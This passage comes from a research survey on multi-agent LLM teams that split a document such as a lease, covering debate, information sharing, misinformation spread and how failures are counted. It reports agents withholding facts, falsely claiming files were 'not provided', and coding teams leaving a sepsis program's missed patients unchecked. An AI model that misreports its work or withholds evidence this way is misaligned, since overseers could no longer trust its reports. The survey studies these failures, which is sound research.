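The result assumes that a wrong answer sways agents as much as a right one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate does help on average if agents state their confidence and the confident ones are more often right. *When Debate Helps* (2026) gives evidence that the gains depend on at least one agent proposing a correct answer at the start.

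When a team divides a document, its workers aren't equally reliable, and unweighted discussion does the most harm to the worker with the relevant passage. Suppose ten workers discuss the fee. The one with clause 7.3 is right 95% of the time and the nine who are guessing are right 10% of the time, so the average is 18.5%. If all ten start with the same total weight and see every answer, the average stays at 18.5% while their beliefs draw together. The nine become slightly more reliable, and the worker with the clause loses most of its advantage.

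A quotation from clause 7.3 ought to prevent this, because it should count for more than an answer without evidence. In *LongAgent*, workers that disagreed shared their source text as well as their answers, which is probably why one worker could prevail over 22.

### Facts that only one agent has

Clause 7.3 can change the others' answers only if worker A brings it up. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests whether agents bring up information that only they have. Its test, HiddenBench, has 65 short decision problems in a format from social psychology called the hidden profile. All the agents get the same facts, which favour a wrong choice. Each agent also gets information that no other agent has, and the right choice becomes clear only when they combine it. Nobody tells the agents that their information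 differs.

In one problem, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that one town has hotels with supplies, another has shelter and volunteers, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, so the hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns, but none looks decisive alone, much like the start date in Schedule 3 of the lease.

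Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did best, at 67.1%. On three of the problems, people were also right less often after group discussion (38.5%) than when they had all the facts from the start (60.4%). A 2012 review of such experiments, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups spent substantially more of their discussion on facts they all knew than on facts only one member had.

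Li and colleagues then changed the discussion format on 18 of the problems to find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent starts by disclosing all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

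Agents could nearly always find the right answer when they had the facts, so the main problem was sharing them. In the structured exchange, each agent had two rounds in which to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the favoured answer might be wrong, then summarised the best evidence and voted. This worked far better than telling agents to share. In a separate test on three problems, GPT-4.1 groups instructed to share everything reached only 46.7%.

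Adding agents didn't help. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but only 0.6 points in groups of seven. However, each group size above four was tested on only five problems, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

HiddenBench deliberately makes the shared facts misleading and doesn't involve reading a document, so we can't use the 30.1% figure to predict how a team would do with a lease. Full disclosure is practical for an agent with a handful of facts, but not for a worker with forty pages. The structured exchange is easier to apply to documents, but a worker would still have to recognise which line in its part is relevant.

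### Scepticism and openness

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments, in 400 runs per model. Groups built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups built on the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

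Most of these groups needed to pay more attention to a lone dissenter, but in another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent needed to pay less. The agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As this rate rose, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%.

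Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help them deal with the liar but also make them more likely to dismiss a correct dissenter. Making them more trusting would do the reverse. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so a better model can apparently improve at one without getting worse at the other.

These weren't document tasks either, but a lead agent faces the same trade-off when only one worker reports a right to end the lease early. If the team has access to the lease, it can look up the clause, which is better than trusting or doubting workers as a general rule.

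### How a wrong answer spreads

Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, did give different agents different texts. They connected 100 agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, in a network and asked questions about books, recently updated Wikipedia articles and news stories. At least 35 of the agents had text that contained the answer. Others had incomplete or incorrect text, or none. Each agent chose between the right answer, a wrong one and "don't know". Then, in each of ten rounds, it saw the answers of the agents connected to it and chose again.

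Jain and colleagues model the result in much the same way as the spread of a disease. At each contact, an agent may switch its answer, with a probability that depends on its current answer, the capability of its model and how many of its neighbours are right. In the simplest version, every agent is either right or wrong. Let A be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in a given period, and B the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The group settles when as many agents are switching one way as the other, which happens when the share that is right equals

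A/(A + B)

With A at 30% and B at 10%, for example, the group settles with 75% of agents right.

But A tends to rise and B to fall when more of an agent's neighbours are right, so a good start tends to reinforce itself, and so does a bad one. If agents respond weakly enough to their neighbours, the group settles on the same mix of right and wrong answers wherever it starts. If they respond strongly, it may be able to settle on several different mixes, and the opening answers may decide which one it reaches. An agent that has the right passage can therefore end up wrong if enough of its neighbours disagree with it.

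Jain and colleagues tested the model on 100 agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, fitting it to the first 150 exchanges. Its predictions of how the share of correct agents would change had a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual results.

The Llama agents did better when they exchanged reasons as well as answers. On the book questions, when agents passed on only their answers, 53.7% ended up right and 46.3% wrong. When they added up to 100 tokens of explanation, 69.7% were right, 20.6% were wrong, and the rest said they didn't know. The published spread for the answer-only condition is large, at about 41 points. If that is a standard deviation, many runs probably ended with nearly all the agents agreeing, sometimes on the right answer and sometimes on the wrong one.

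It also mattered which agents had the correct text. More agents ended up right when it went to well-connected agents or to those at the start of a chain. Giving it to less influential agents made little difference. The designer of a lease-reading team can't easily use this, because the connections between agents are usually set before the tenant asks her question, and the question determines which part of the lease is important.

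Larger networks weren't reliably better. On the Wikipedia questions, adding agents lowered the share of correct answers because the extra agents had learned the same outdated facts.

The reported percentages were measured at the end of the discussion, so they include both agents that others misled and agents that were wrong from the start. The model is also small and old, and the agents chose from fixed answers instead of writing their own. Still, this experiment is the most similar of these to a team reading a document, and its results fit the HiddenBench finding that agents need to share their evidence along with their answers.

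### When an agent has read something false

A worker may disagree with a correct colleague because it has read something misleading, such as an old draft of the lease. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, using general questions on facts, common sense and moral judgement. One, two or all three agents in a group received a passage supporting a wrong answer, though none was trying to deceive the others. For comparison, groups with the same passages voted without discussion.

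When one of the three agents had the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested. In a silent vote, the two correct agents would have outvoted the misled one, but discussion gave it a chance to win them over. When two or all three agents had the false passage, debate with a final vote beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, though mostly for two of the models. Even so, groups in which every agent had the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't seen it.

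The misled agent wasn't unusually persuasive. When an agent without the passage disagreed with it, that agent was no more likely to adopt its answer than the answer of any other dissenter. But the misled agent disagreed more often, so it had more chances. The order of speaking also mattered. Others adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

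True information could also spread. On common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none. Agents can partly judge a common-sense claim for themselves, unlike a claim about a private lease.

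Becker and colleagues also added one sentence to the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had the false passage, this raised accuracy by up to 18 points in debates that ended with a vote, and it did no significant harm when the passage was true. An agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, possibly because the others had already settled on their answers.

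Adding the warning sentence looks like an easy improvement, but a team answering questions about a document would have to word it carefully. The lease is the authority on its own terms, so the warning should apply to other agents' reports and not to the lease itself. The effects would probably differ in size for such a team, because the debates used only passages that two model judges had confirmed as misleading.

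### Checks that nobody makes

An agent may also notice a problem and leave it for another agent to handle. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found it in teams of Claude models writing software.

In one task, a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a set limit. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss. Teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but no more than about 5 for the two other models.

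Each coder worked on its own module, and often no agent tested the finished program on patient records. Agents that did see the program miss patients were less likely to fix the problem than an agent working alone. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, seen the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to 4 points.

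Letting agents review each other's modules didn't reliably help. A group chat helped some models but not others. Naming one coder "safety lead", with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, raised the score by an average of 26 points. When the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements, the gain was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across models.

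Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in a second software task, a news recommender, where the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. The explanation also relies on another model's judgements, based on the transcripts, of who had tested or fixed what. That model had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgements.

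No team in this study answered questions about a document, but responsibility can lapse in a similar way in teams that do. Each worker is responsible for its own part of the lease, and the lead may treat the workers' facts as already checked, so no agent is responsible for comparing the final answer with the lease. The safety lead had authority as well as responsibility, so giving one agent that job would probably help only if it could also read the whole lease and change the answer.

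### Training agents to share

Prompts and roles don't change the model itself. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to train small models to share information. In their training game, a team picks the best of four options from a table of ratings, but each agent sees only some of the ratings. The software has the whole table, so it can calculate how much each message helps.

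Let Pᵢ be the probability that the correct option is best, given what agent i knows. The team's uncertainty is

−Σ log₂ Pᵢ

and a message earns a reward according to how much it reduces this sum. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits. Repeating a rating that everyone knows is worth nothing. A statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it, so a lucky guess earns none, and an invented rating brings a penalty. Agents also earn rewards for asking for useful ratings and for using what they learn.

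Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven other tasks. One of these, SplitQA, is a small document task with four agents. Two agents each hold one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and the other two hold irrelevant paragraphs. The table shows results before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenBench, correct | 64.2% → 75.0% | 64.6% → 71.9% | 33.9% → 40.0% |
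| SplitQA, correct | 57.5% → 60.0% | 57.5% → 57.9% | 20.0% → 28.2% |
| SplitQA, agents with a needed paragraph that stated its supporting fact | 52.9% → 58.2% | 56.8% → 62.9% | 33.6% → 35.7% |

All three models improved on all seven tasks, but the Qwen models gained little on SplitQA. There were only 70 questions, and scores typically varied by four to six points between runs, so the Qwen gains could be chance, though Gemma's is less likely to be. The agents probably got some answers right from memory or from a single paragraph, since the questions come from a public dataset about Wikipedia. After training, Qwen3 8B's teams got 60.0% right even though only 58.2% of the agents given a needed paragraph stated the fact in it.

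Chen and colleagues also had the conversations from three of the tasks checked for common failures. After training, agents ignored another agent's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without a needed clarification in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. They still repeated steps in about 85%, and failed to recognise when to stop in 22.4%, up from 18.5%. The share of conversations in which agents withheld information barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%, although agents were stating more of their private facts. One withheld fact may be enough to count against a whole conversation, and agents still withheld many. In SplitQA, between 37% and 64% of the agents with a needed paragraph never stated its supporting fact after training.

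## How often do these failures occur, and can automatic counts be trusted?

Failure rates in experiments so far range from a few per cent to more than 80%, and their average wouldn't predict how often a team will make mistakes about a particular lease.

Reported failure rates differ partly because researchers count different things. Suppose each worker without the relevant clause has a 5% chance of inventing a fee. If 42 of a team's 43 workers lack the clause and err independently, the lead receives at least one invented fee on 1 − 0.95⁴² ≈ 88% of questions. If the lead rejects most of these fees, perhaps 10% of final answers contain one. The same team has a failure rate of 5%, 88% or 10%, depending on whether researchers count worker replies, questions or final answers.

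Failures also vary with the model, the document and how the agents are arranged. On the same examples of partial evidence, Gemma wrongly answered "no" almost twice as often as Claude Haiku, and GPT 5.4 damaged long documents more than short ones. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that letting debating agents retrieve evidence cut their failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts.

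### What the classifications count

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems with the help of six expert annotators. Their scheme, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types, grouped under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. They applied it to 1,642 records of runs on programming, mathematics and general assistance tasks, so none of the frequencies describe answering questions about a document.

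Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 debates on eight sets of questions, in fields including medicine, finance and programming. The groups got 3,543 wrong, and the researchers classified the failures in the 3,211 of those that lasted more than one round. Language models did most of the classifying. The table lists the types of failure closest to those of a team answering questions about a document.

| Type of failure | Source | Frequency |
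| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect verification | Cemri and colleagues | 9.1% of labels |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Cemri and colleagues | 6.8% of labels |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Cemri and colleagues | 1.9% of labels |
| Withholding information | Cemri and colleagues | under 1% of labels |
| Evidence not found, or matched to the wrong thing | Pitre and colleagues | 22.3% of failed debates |
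| Weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence | Pitre and colleagues | 17.7% of failed debates |
| Information missing because of roles or access | Pitre and colleagues | 12.2% of failed debates |
| Evidence ignored or not shared | Pitre and colleagues | 9.3% of failed debates |
| Agreement that hides a real conflict | Pitre and colleagues | 4.8% of failed debates |
| Poor information sharing | Pitre and colleagues | 0.9% of failed debates |

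The two sets of percentages aren't comparable. Those from Cemri and colleagues add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all labels, while a debate in the other study could have several labels. This difference in counting can change the percentages a lot. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% to 94% of failed runs, depending on the model, and in 14% to 50% of successful ones.

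How the agents are arranged also affects these profiles. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out that several of the MAST failure types can occur only if agents communicate. A single agent can't ignore another agent, so it will look better on those types however poor its answers are. Cemri and colleagues also report overall failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for their systems, but these rates can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differed.

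An error labeled in a failed debate didn't necessarily cause the failure. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of a sample of 500 debates that ended with the right answer. Errors in using tools and evidence were about as common in those debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%). Premature consensus, where agents agree before checking, looked far more harmful because it occurred in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones.

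But the labelling differed between the two groups, because the model was told to explain the failure in failed debates and wasn't told the outcome of successful ones. Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 304 other debates, half of them correct, without telling it any of the outcomes. Premature consensus was almost as common in the correct debates as in the incorrect ones. This second analysis paired debates on the same questions, favoured longer debates and used a more explicit definition, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, some of the gap between 20% and 71% may exist because a model is more likely to find a fault in a debate when it is told that the debate failed.

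### Failures that the classifications miss

Withheld information is rare in both schemes, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on sharing. In the planted-conflict test, workers left at least one figure out of their reports for most of the pairs they had read. In SplitQA, many agents never stated the fact they held.

The low counts are partly due to the tasks, since agents that all start with the same question and evidence have little to withhold. But omissions are also hard to see in a transcript, because an annotator can recognise one only by comparing what an agent wrote with what it had read. The researchers in the planted-conflict test could do this because they knew which two figures to look for. So the low counts may reflect what annotators can notice more than how often agents leave things out.

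Neither scheme has a specific label for a false claim that something is missing, but *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) calls it "confident false missing". The paper covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and each had private files. In one legal task, an agent's final document listed an expert report and a spreadsheet as "not provided". Other agents had both files, but the agent that wrote the document had never contacted them.

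Shekkizhar and colleagues found such cases by checking agents' claims against logs of what each agent had. The score for the finished work doesn't reveal these cases, and without the logs an outsider can't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. The researchers say their results show which failures occur but not how often they occur, so there is still no general rate for false absence claims. Their setting also differs from a lease team, whose lead normally sends the question to every worker.

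Schemes for agents that work with documents distinguish more kinds of reading failure than the team schemes do. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of accounting agents, has separate labels for never finding the right source, finding it but not opening it, opening it but missing the relevant information, and citing a source that doesn't support the claim. The team schemes don't separate all of these failures, although the failures need different repairs. MAST and the debate scheme also lack a specific label for leaving out a condition, as worker A did with the notice period, or for answering "no" about more text than the agent read.

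### How closely do annotators agree?

Raw agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If two annotators each mark a random 5% of outputs as wrong, they will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 between people using MAST, and 0.77 between people and a model judge. Without examples in its prompt, the judge reached only 0.58.

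Other researchers have found the categories harder to apply. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators practised on examples and then sorted failures into four categories taken from MAST. Their agreement on the main category had a kappa of 0.62. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, model judges with the same inputs and the same definitions of failure still disagreed about what had gone wrong.

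Pitre and colleagues had three people label 200 failed debates. The overlap between their labels (shared labels as a fraction of all labels used) was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific types. An automatic process extracted evidence from each debate and then assigned types in several steps. Its labels matched the final human ones well, scoring 0.91 out of 1 for broad categories and 0.84 for specific types. Models that read a whole debate and labelled it directly were unreliable, especially for specific types.

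High agreement shows that judges apply a rule consistently, but they can all be applying the wrong rule.

### When reporting an error counts as making one

Suppose a team is planning a trip to Barcelona, and the agent that books the flights has the wrong city. Another agent could write either of these sentences:

- "We fly to Lisbon on Monday."
- "The booking agent has us flying to Lisbon, but the trip is to Barcelona."

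The first statement is false, while the second attributes the false claim to a colleague and corrects it. A judge that flags any statement incompatible with the correct destination will flag both.

In a June 2026 paper, Carson Rodrigues reported that the rate of false statements rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when agents sent everything they wrote to their teammates. The paper called this contamination, meaning that one agent's error had spread to the others. A later version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws the claim. The original runs had saved only the judge's summaries, not the agents' outputs, so Rodrigues re-scored outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment.

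In that version, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a five- or seven-day trip for two people. They had to get six facts right: the destination, airport, dates, budget, weather and trip length. Rodrigues gave the booking agent the wrong destination and airport, with instructions to repeat them in every update. The advisor had the weather for the wrong month, and the planner's notes covered only part of the trip. In one condition, the agents exchanged no messages. In another, each agent received everything the other two wrote, and pairs of agents compared notes and tried to settle contradictions.

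The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, read eight outputs from each run and listed the facts that each output contradicted. Any incompatible statement counted as a contradiction, and an output's score was the number of flagged facts divided by six.

Rodrigues set the rules for the re-score before starting, then had three models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba label every fact in 1,832 outputs, with the majority label counting. The labels were that the output asserted a wrong value, only reported a wrong value from another source, asserted the right value, or didn't address the fact. The old score roughly corresponds to the first two labels combined, while the corrected score uses only the first. The table shows the results for teams built on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 25 runs without messages and 10 with full sharing.

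| Score | No messages | Full sharing | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
| New judges, asserted or reported | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| New judges, only reported | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| New judges, asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The increase came from outputs that reported the wrong destination without asserting it. The change in asserted errors has a 95% confidence interval from −0.046 to +0.004, so it may be zero. Under full sharing, the new judges labelled 49 of the 50 judged outputs from the planner and the advisor as reporting the wrong destination, and none as asserting it.

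Simple arithmetic shows how high the old score could rise without any agent being misled. The wrong destination affects two of the six facts, because the airport goes with it, and the planner and advisor write five of the eight judged outputs. If all five mention both wrong values, the score rises by

(2/6) × (5/8) ≈ 0.208

The measured rise in reports from these two agents was 0.204, close to that maximum. Meanwhile, the share of the booking agent's outputs that asserted the wrong destination fell from 96% to 80% once it received its teammates' messages.

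The result is less clear in some tests. With Llama 3.3 70B agents, 2 of 40 outputs from teammates adopted the wrong destination. In November, Rodrigues ran 40 more trials per condition with Haiku agents and two Claude judges. Sharing lowered asserted errors by 0.051 when both judges had to agree on an error, but raised them by 0.016 when one judge was enough. Even that rise is a small fraction of the original 0.265. In 16 trials per condition with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, asserted errors fell from 0.156 to 0.018, while mentions of wrong values rose.

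No person has checked the new labels yet, and some outputs are hard to classify. One planner wrote "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)" in its summary. The judges counted this as a report, although a reader could take it as the plan. The prompts also told agents to flag discrepancies, which made reports more likely. But when Rodrigues removed those instructions in the November trials, sharing still increased the number of reports.

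The old rule is noisy and, worse, rewards agents for hiding disagreement. An agent that ignored the Lisbon booking would score better than one that warned its teammates. Likewise, a lead agent that told the tenant "one worker found no right to leave early, but clause 7.3 gives one" would score worse than one that didn't mention the first worker's finding.

Programs that search for wrong numbers can also count corrections as errors. In Singh and Pawar's chain with handoff checks, most of the planted figures were still in the Analyst's output after a note had corrected them. Some may have been in sentences such as "the earlier figure of $71.2 billion was wrong", which the program couldn't distinguish from a repeated error.

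### What would a sound count need?

A more reliable automatic count would start from the text each agent received. Worker B's claim that section 7 has no term about leaving early is false, but the lease alone doesn't show whether B overlooked clause 7.3 or never received it. If the lead agent repeats the claim, its answer matches B's reply but contradicts the lease. Each claim therefore needs to be checked against both the agent's own context and the whole document, which also helps locate the step where an error began.

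The next step is to separate the claims an agent asserts from those it only reports. Reported claims still matter, especially in the final answer. If the lead writes "According to one worker, the landlord must agree" and stops there, it hasn't asserted the claim, but the tenant will probably believe it. A lead could also avoid nearly all responsibility by attributing everything to its workers. So the count should include false reports and record whether the answer goes on to resolve them.

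Claims that something is present should be scored separately from claims that it is absent. Suppose a document is split among 43 workers and a clause appears in only one part. If every worker replies "not in my part", 42 of the 43 replies are correct, an accuracy of 97.7%, but the team never finds the clause. The fabrication rate is zero and the miss rate is 100%, so a count should include both rates. It should also separately track every "no" that goes beyond what the worker read, even if that answer is true.

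*Beyond Top-K* (2026), a comparison of ways to search a document, shows why it matters to count both answers to unanswerable questions and refusals to answer answerable ones. Of its 51 questions about one document, five had no answer in it. A system that searched by similarity of meaning answered four of those five anyway. Another, in which an agent ran the searches, answered none of them, but it also declined to answer eight questions that did have answers. A plain text search avoided both mistakes, though five unanswerable questions are too few to rank the systems.

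Finally, someone has to check a sample of the judge's labels by hand. If π is the true error rate, s the share of real errors that the judge catches, and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

sπ + f(1 − π)

If 2% of claims are wrong, a judge that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims will flag 6.7% of all claims, and nearly three quarters of those flags will be false. If the sample gives good estimates of the share of errors the judge catches (s) and the share of sound claims it wrongly flags (f), the true rate can be estimated as (measured rate − f)/(s − f). The sample has to include every team arrangement being compared, because f can differ between them. In the travel experiment, the judge had many more accurate reports to flag by mistake when agents shared messages, so a correction based only on teams that didn't share messages would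 have left most of the false increase in place.

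## How should the reading be divided and conflicting answers combined?

Dividing a lease among workers gives each one less to read, so each overlooks less. But facts that need to be read together can end up with different workers, and the lead can make mistakes when it combines their replies. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to separate these effects and work out when dividing a document helps.

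### Where a divided team loses accuracy

Suppose a perfect answer scores 1. Now imagine a team with the best possible lead, whose workers write the best notes that the reporting format allows. If this team scores 0.9, the missing tenth comes from links between parts that such notes can't carry. Put the real lead back, still with ideal notes, and the score might fall to 0.72, which is a loss from combining. Put the real workers back too, and it might fall to 0.54, which is a loss from reading. The score is the product of the share that survives each step:

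0.9 (links) × 0.8 (combining) × 0.75 (reading) = 0.54

Xu and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each share, so that the losses add up:

total loss = link loss + combining loss + reading loss

How many links the workers lose depends on the reporting format. If it let them copy out their whole parts, they would lose no links, but the lead would have to read the entire document.

Nobody can observe these losses directly, so Xu and colleagues inferred them from how scores changed with the size of the parts. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

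Links between passages mattered most when the models had to identify a character whose name was hidden in a script. One scene might show that the speaker is the sheriff's brother and another might name the brother, so a worker that read only one of the scenes couldn't answer. This was the only task where dividing the text did worse than the best single reading. Finding the tenant's earliest leaving date is similar, because the start date and the right to leave are in different places.

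Reading losses were largest on tasks such as finding the second smallest number in a long list. Splitting the list helped because each worker had fewer numbers to scan. Splitting the input also helped with summaries and open questions about long texts, but made little difference for looking up a single value.

The evidence on combining is weaker. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list, and one worker's part contains 1 and 8 while the other's contains 2 and 9. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its part, the lead gets 8 and 9 and can't find the correct answer, 2. If each returns its two smallest numbers, the lead can find it. Xu and colleagues had a planning model write instructions of the second kind, and scores rose. They attribute the gain to a smaller combining loss, but by their own definitions much of it comes from a smaller link loss, since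 even a perfect lead couldn't get 2 from reports of 8 and 9. None of the experiments isolates a pure combining loss, in which the lead receives all four numbers and picks the wrong one.

### Does a long enough document always favour a team?

Xu and colleagues also prove that a team of weaker models eventually beats one strong model as documents get longer. They assume that the strong model's loss grows faster than the length of the text and that each part adds at most a fixed amount to the team's loss.

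This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because if the loss grows in proportion to length, the score shrinks exponentially, so the team may score higher only when both scores are poor. The first assumption is also doubtful for many newer models, whose scores in *ATLAS* mostly fell too slowly to meet it, at least up to 128,000 tokens.

The best size for a part varied with the model and the task. For open questions, it was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4o mini and 16,000 for Llama 3.1 70B. Trying each size on only five documents was enough to find a best size for all three models tested on these questions, though it worked less well for summaries. Overlapping the parts by 1,000 tokens had mixed results for Llama, with mostly small benefits. An overlap could still keep a clause whole when the splitter would otherwise cut it in two, but it can't bring together details that are far apart, such as a start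 date on the first page and a schedule at the back.

### A split that didn't help

Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, tested dividing the reading on 817 questions about 115 documents of 100 pages or more (121 on average). Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the pages as images. The service accepted at most 100 images per request, so for longer documents the software packed several pages into each image, which made the text smaller.

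To avoid this, Ak and colleagues split each document into parts of at most 100 pages, had the model answer from each part separately, and then had it combine the answers. This scored 0.193, against 0.204 for the single request with shrunken pages. The difference is too small to mean much, but both scores are far below the 0.444 that the single request reached on documents under 100 pages.

Ak and colleagues conclude that most of the drop comes from reading a whole document of this length as images, and that splitting it loses context that many questions need. Their other results make this doubtful. The table gives scores for documents of similar length from the same collection.

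| Method | 100–125 pages | 125–150 pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 as an agent that chooses what to open | 0.653 | 0.663 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with five pages chosen by an image search | 0.641 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with every page as a separate image | 0.582 | 0.559 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with the extracted text of the whole document | 0.569 | 0.553 |

A much smaller model read every page and scored nearly three times as high as the divided system, so length alone can't explain the divided system's low score. Sonnet seems to have had particular trouble with large numbers of page images, and a single request could still contain up to 100 of them after the split. The documents were short enough that two parts covered each one. The experiment therefore shows that dividing documents into large parts didn't help this model, but it doesn't show whether smaller parts would have.

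The agent in the top row could search the text and open pages, tables and figures. Working this way requires a capable model. On a second collection, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.471 as an agent and 0.551 when given five pages, while Sonnet scored 0.625 as an agent and 0.533 when given five pages. An agent that opens only a few pages also can't justify answering "no" to a question about the whole document.

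### One agent with the same allowance

A team usually generates more text than a single agent, so it may do better only because it does more work. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compares single agents with teams under the same limit on reasoning tokens, which a team's members divide among themselves. The table averages accuracy over four models and two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

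| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Chain of agents | Different roles in parallel | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

The teams led at the 100-token limit partly because they used more reasoning tokens than the single agent. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain reported about 320 reasoning tokens under that limit, while the single agent reported 84. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was ahead, and at 10,000 two of the team designs had nearly caught up but needed more tokens. On the same set of questions, Qwen3's debating agents used about 4,500 reasoning tokens and reached 24.4% accuracy, while the single agent used about 1,500 and reached 27.1%.

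Tran and Kiela also examined questions on which the single agent and the chain disagreed when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the chain was right on 72. In 23 of the chain's 124 failures, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The same happened in 9 of the single agent's 72 failures.

Some teams did better than a single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder questions, against 41.9% for one agent. The single agent's score rose to 45.5% when a prompt told it to consider several interpretations first. The chain also beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in a model's reasoning with random ones before it answered. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, and also when they inserted irrelevant sentences, which is perhaps the test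 closest to reading a long lease.

But the agents in this study answered from memory, without reading a document, and each received the full question. The results are therefore about dividing the reasoning, whereas a lease team divides the reading. When agents had documents to read, the teams in which delegation was optional caught more planted conflicts than a single agent with comparable spending.

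### What should a worker send back?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, argue that a bare answer from each worker gives the lead too little to combine. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Each worker returns the relevant facts from its part, its reasoning, an answer, and a confidence score out of 5. If the part doesn't help, the answer is "NO INFORMATION", and later steps ignore it.
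2. If the reports are too long for the lead, a model merges them in groups into new reports of the same form, and repeats this until they fit.
3. The lead answers from the remaining reports, using the confidence scores to settle conflicts.

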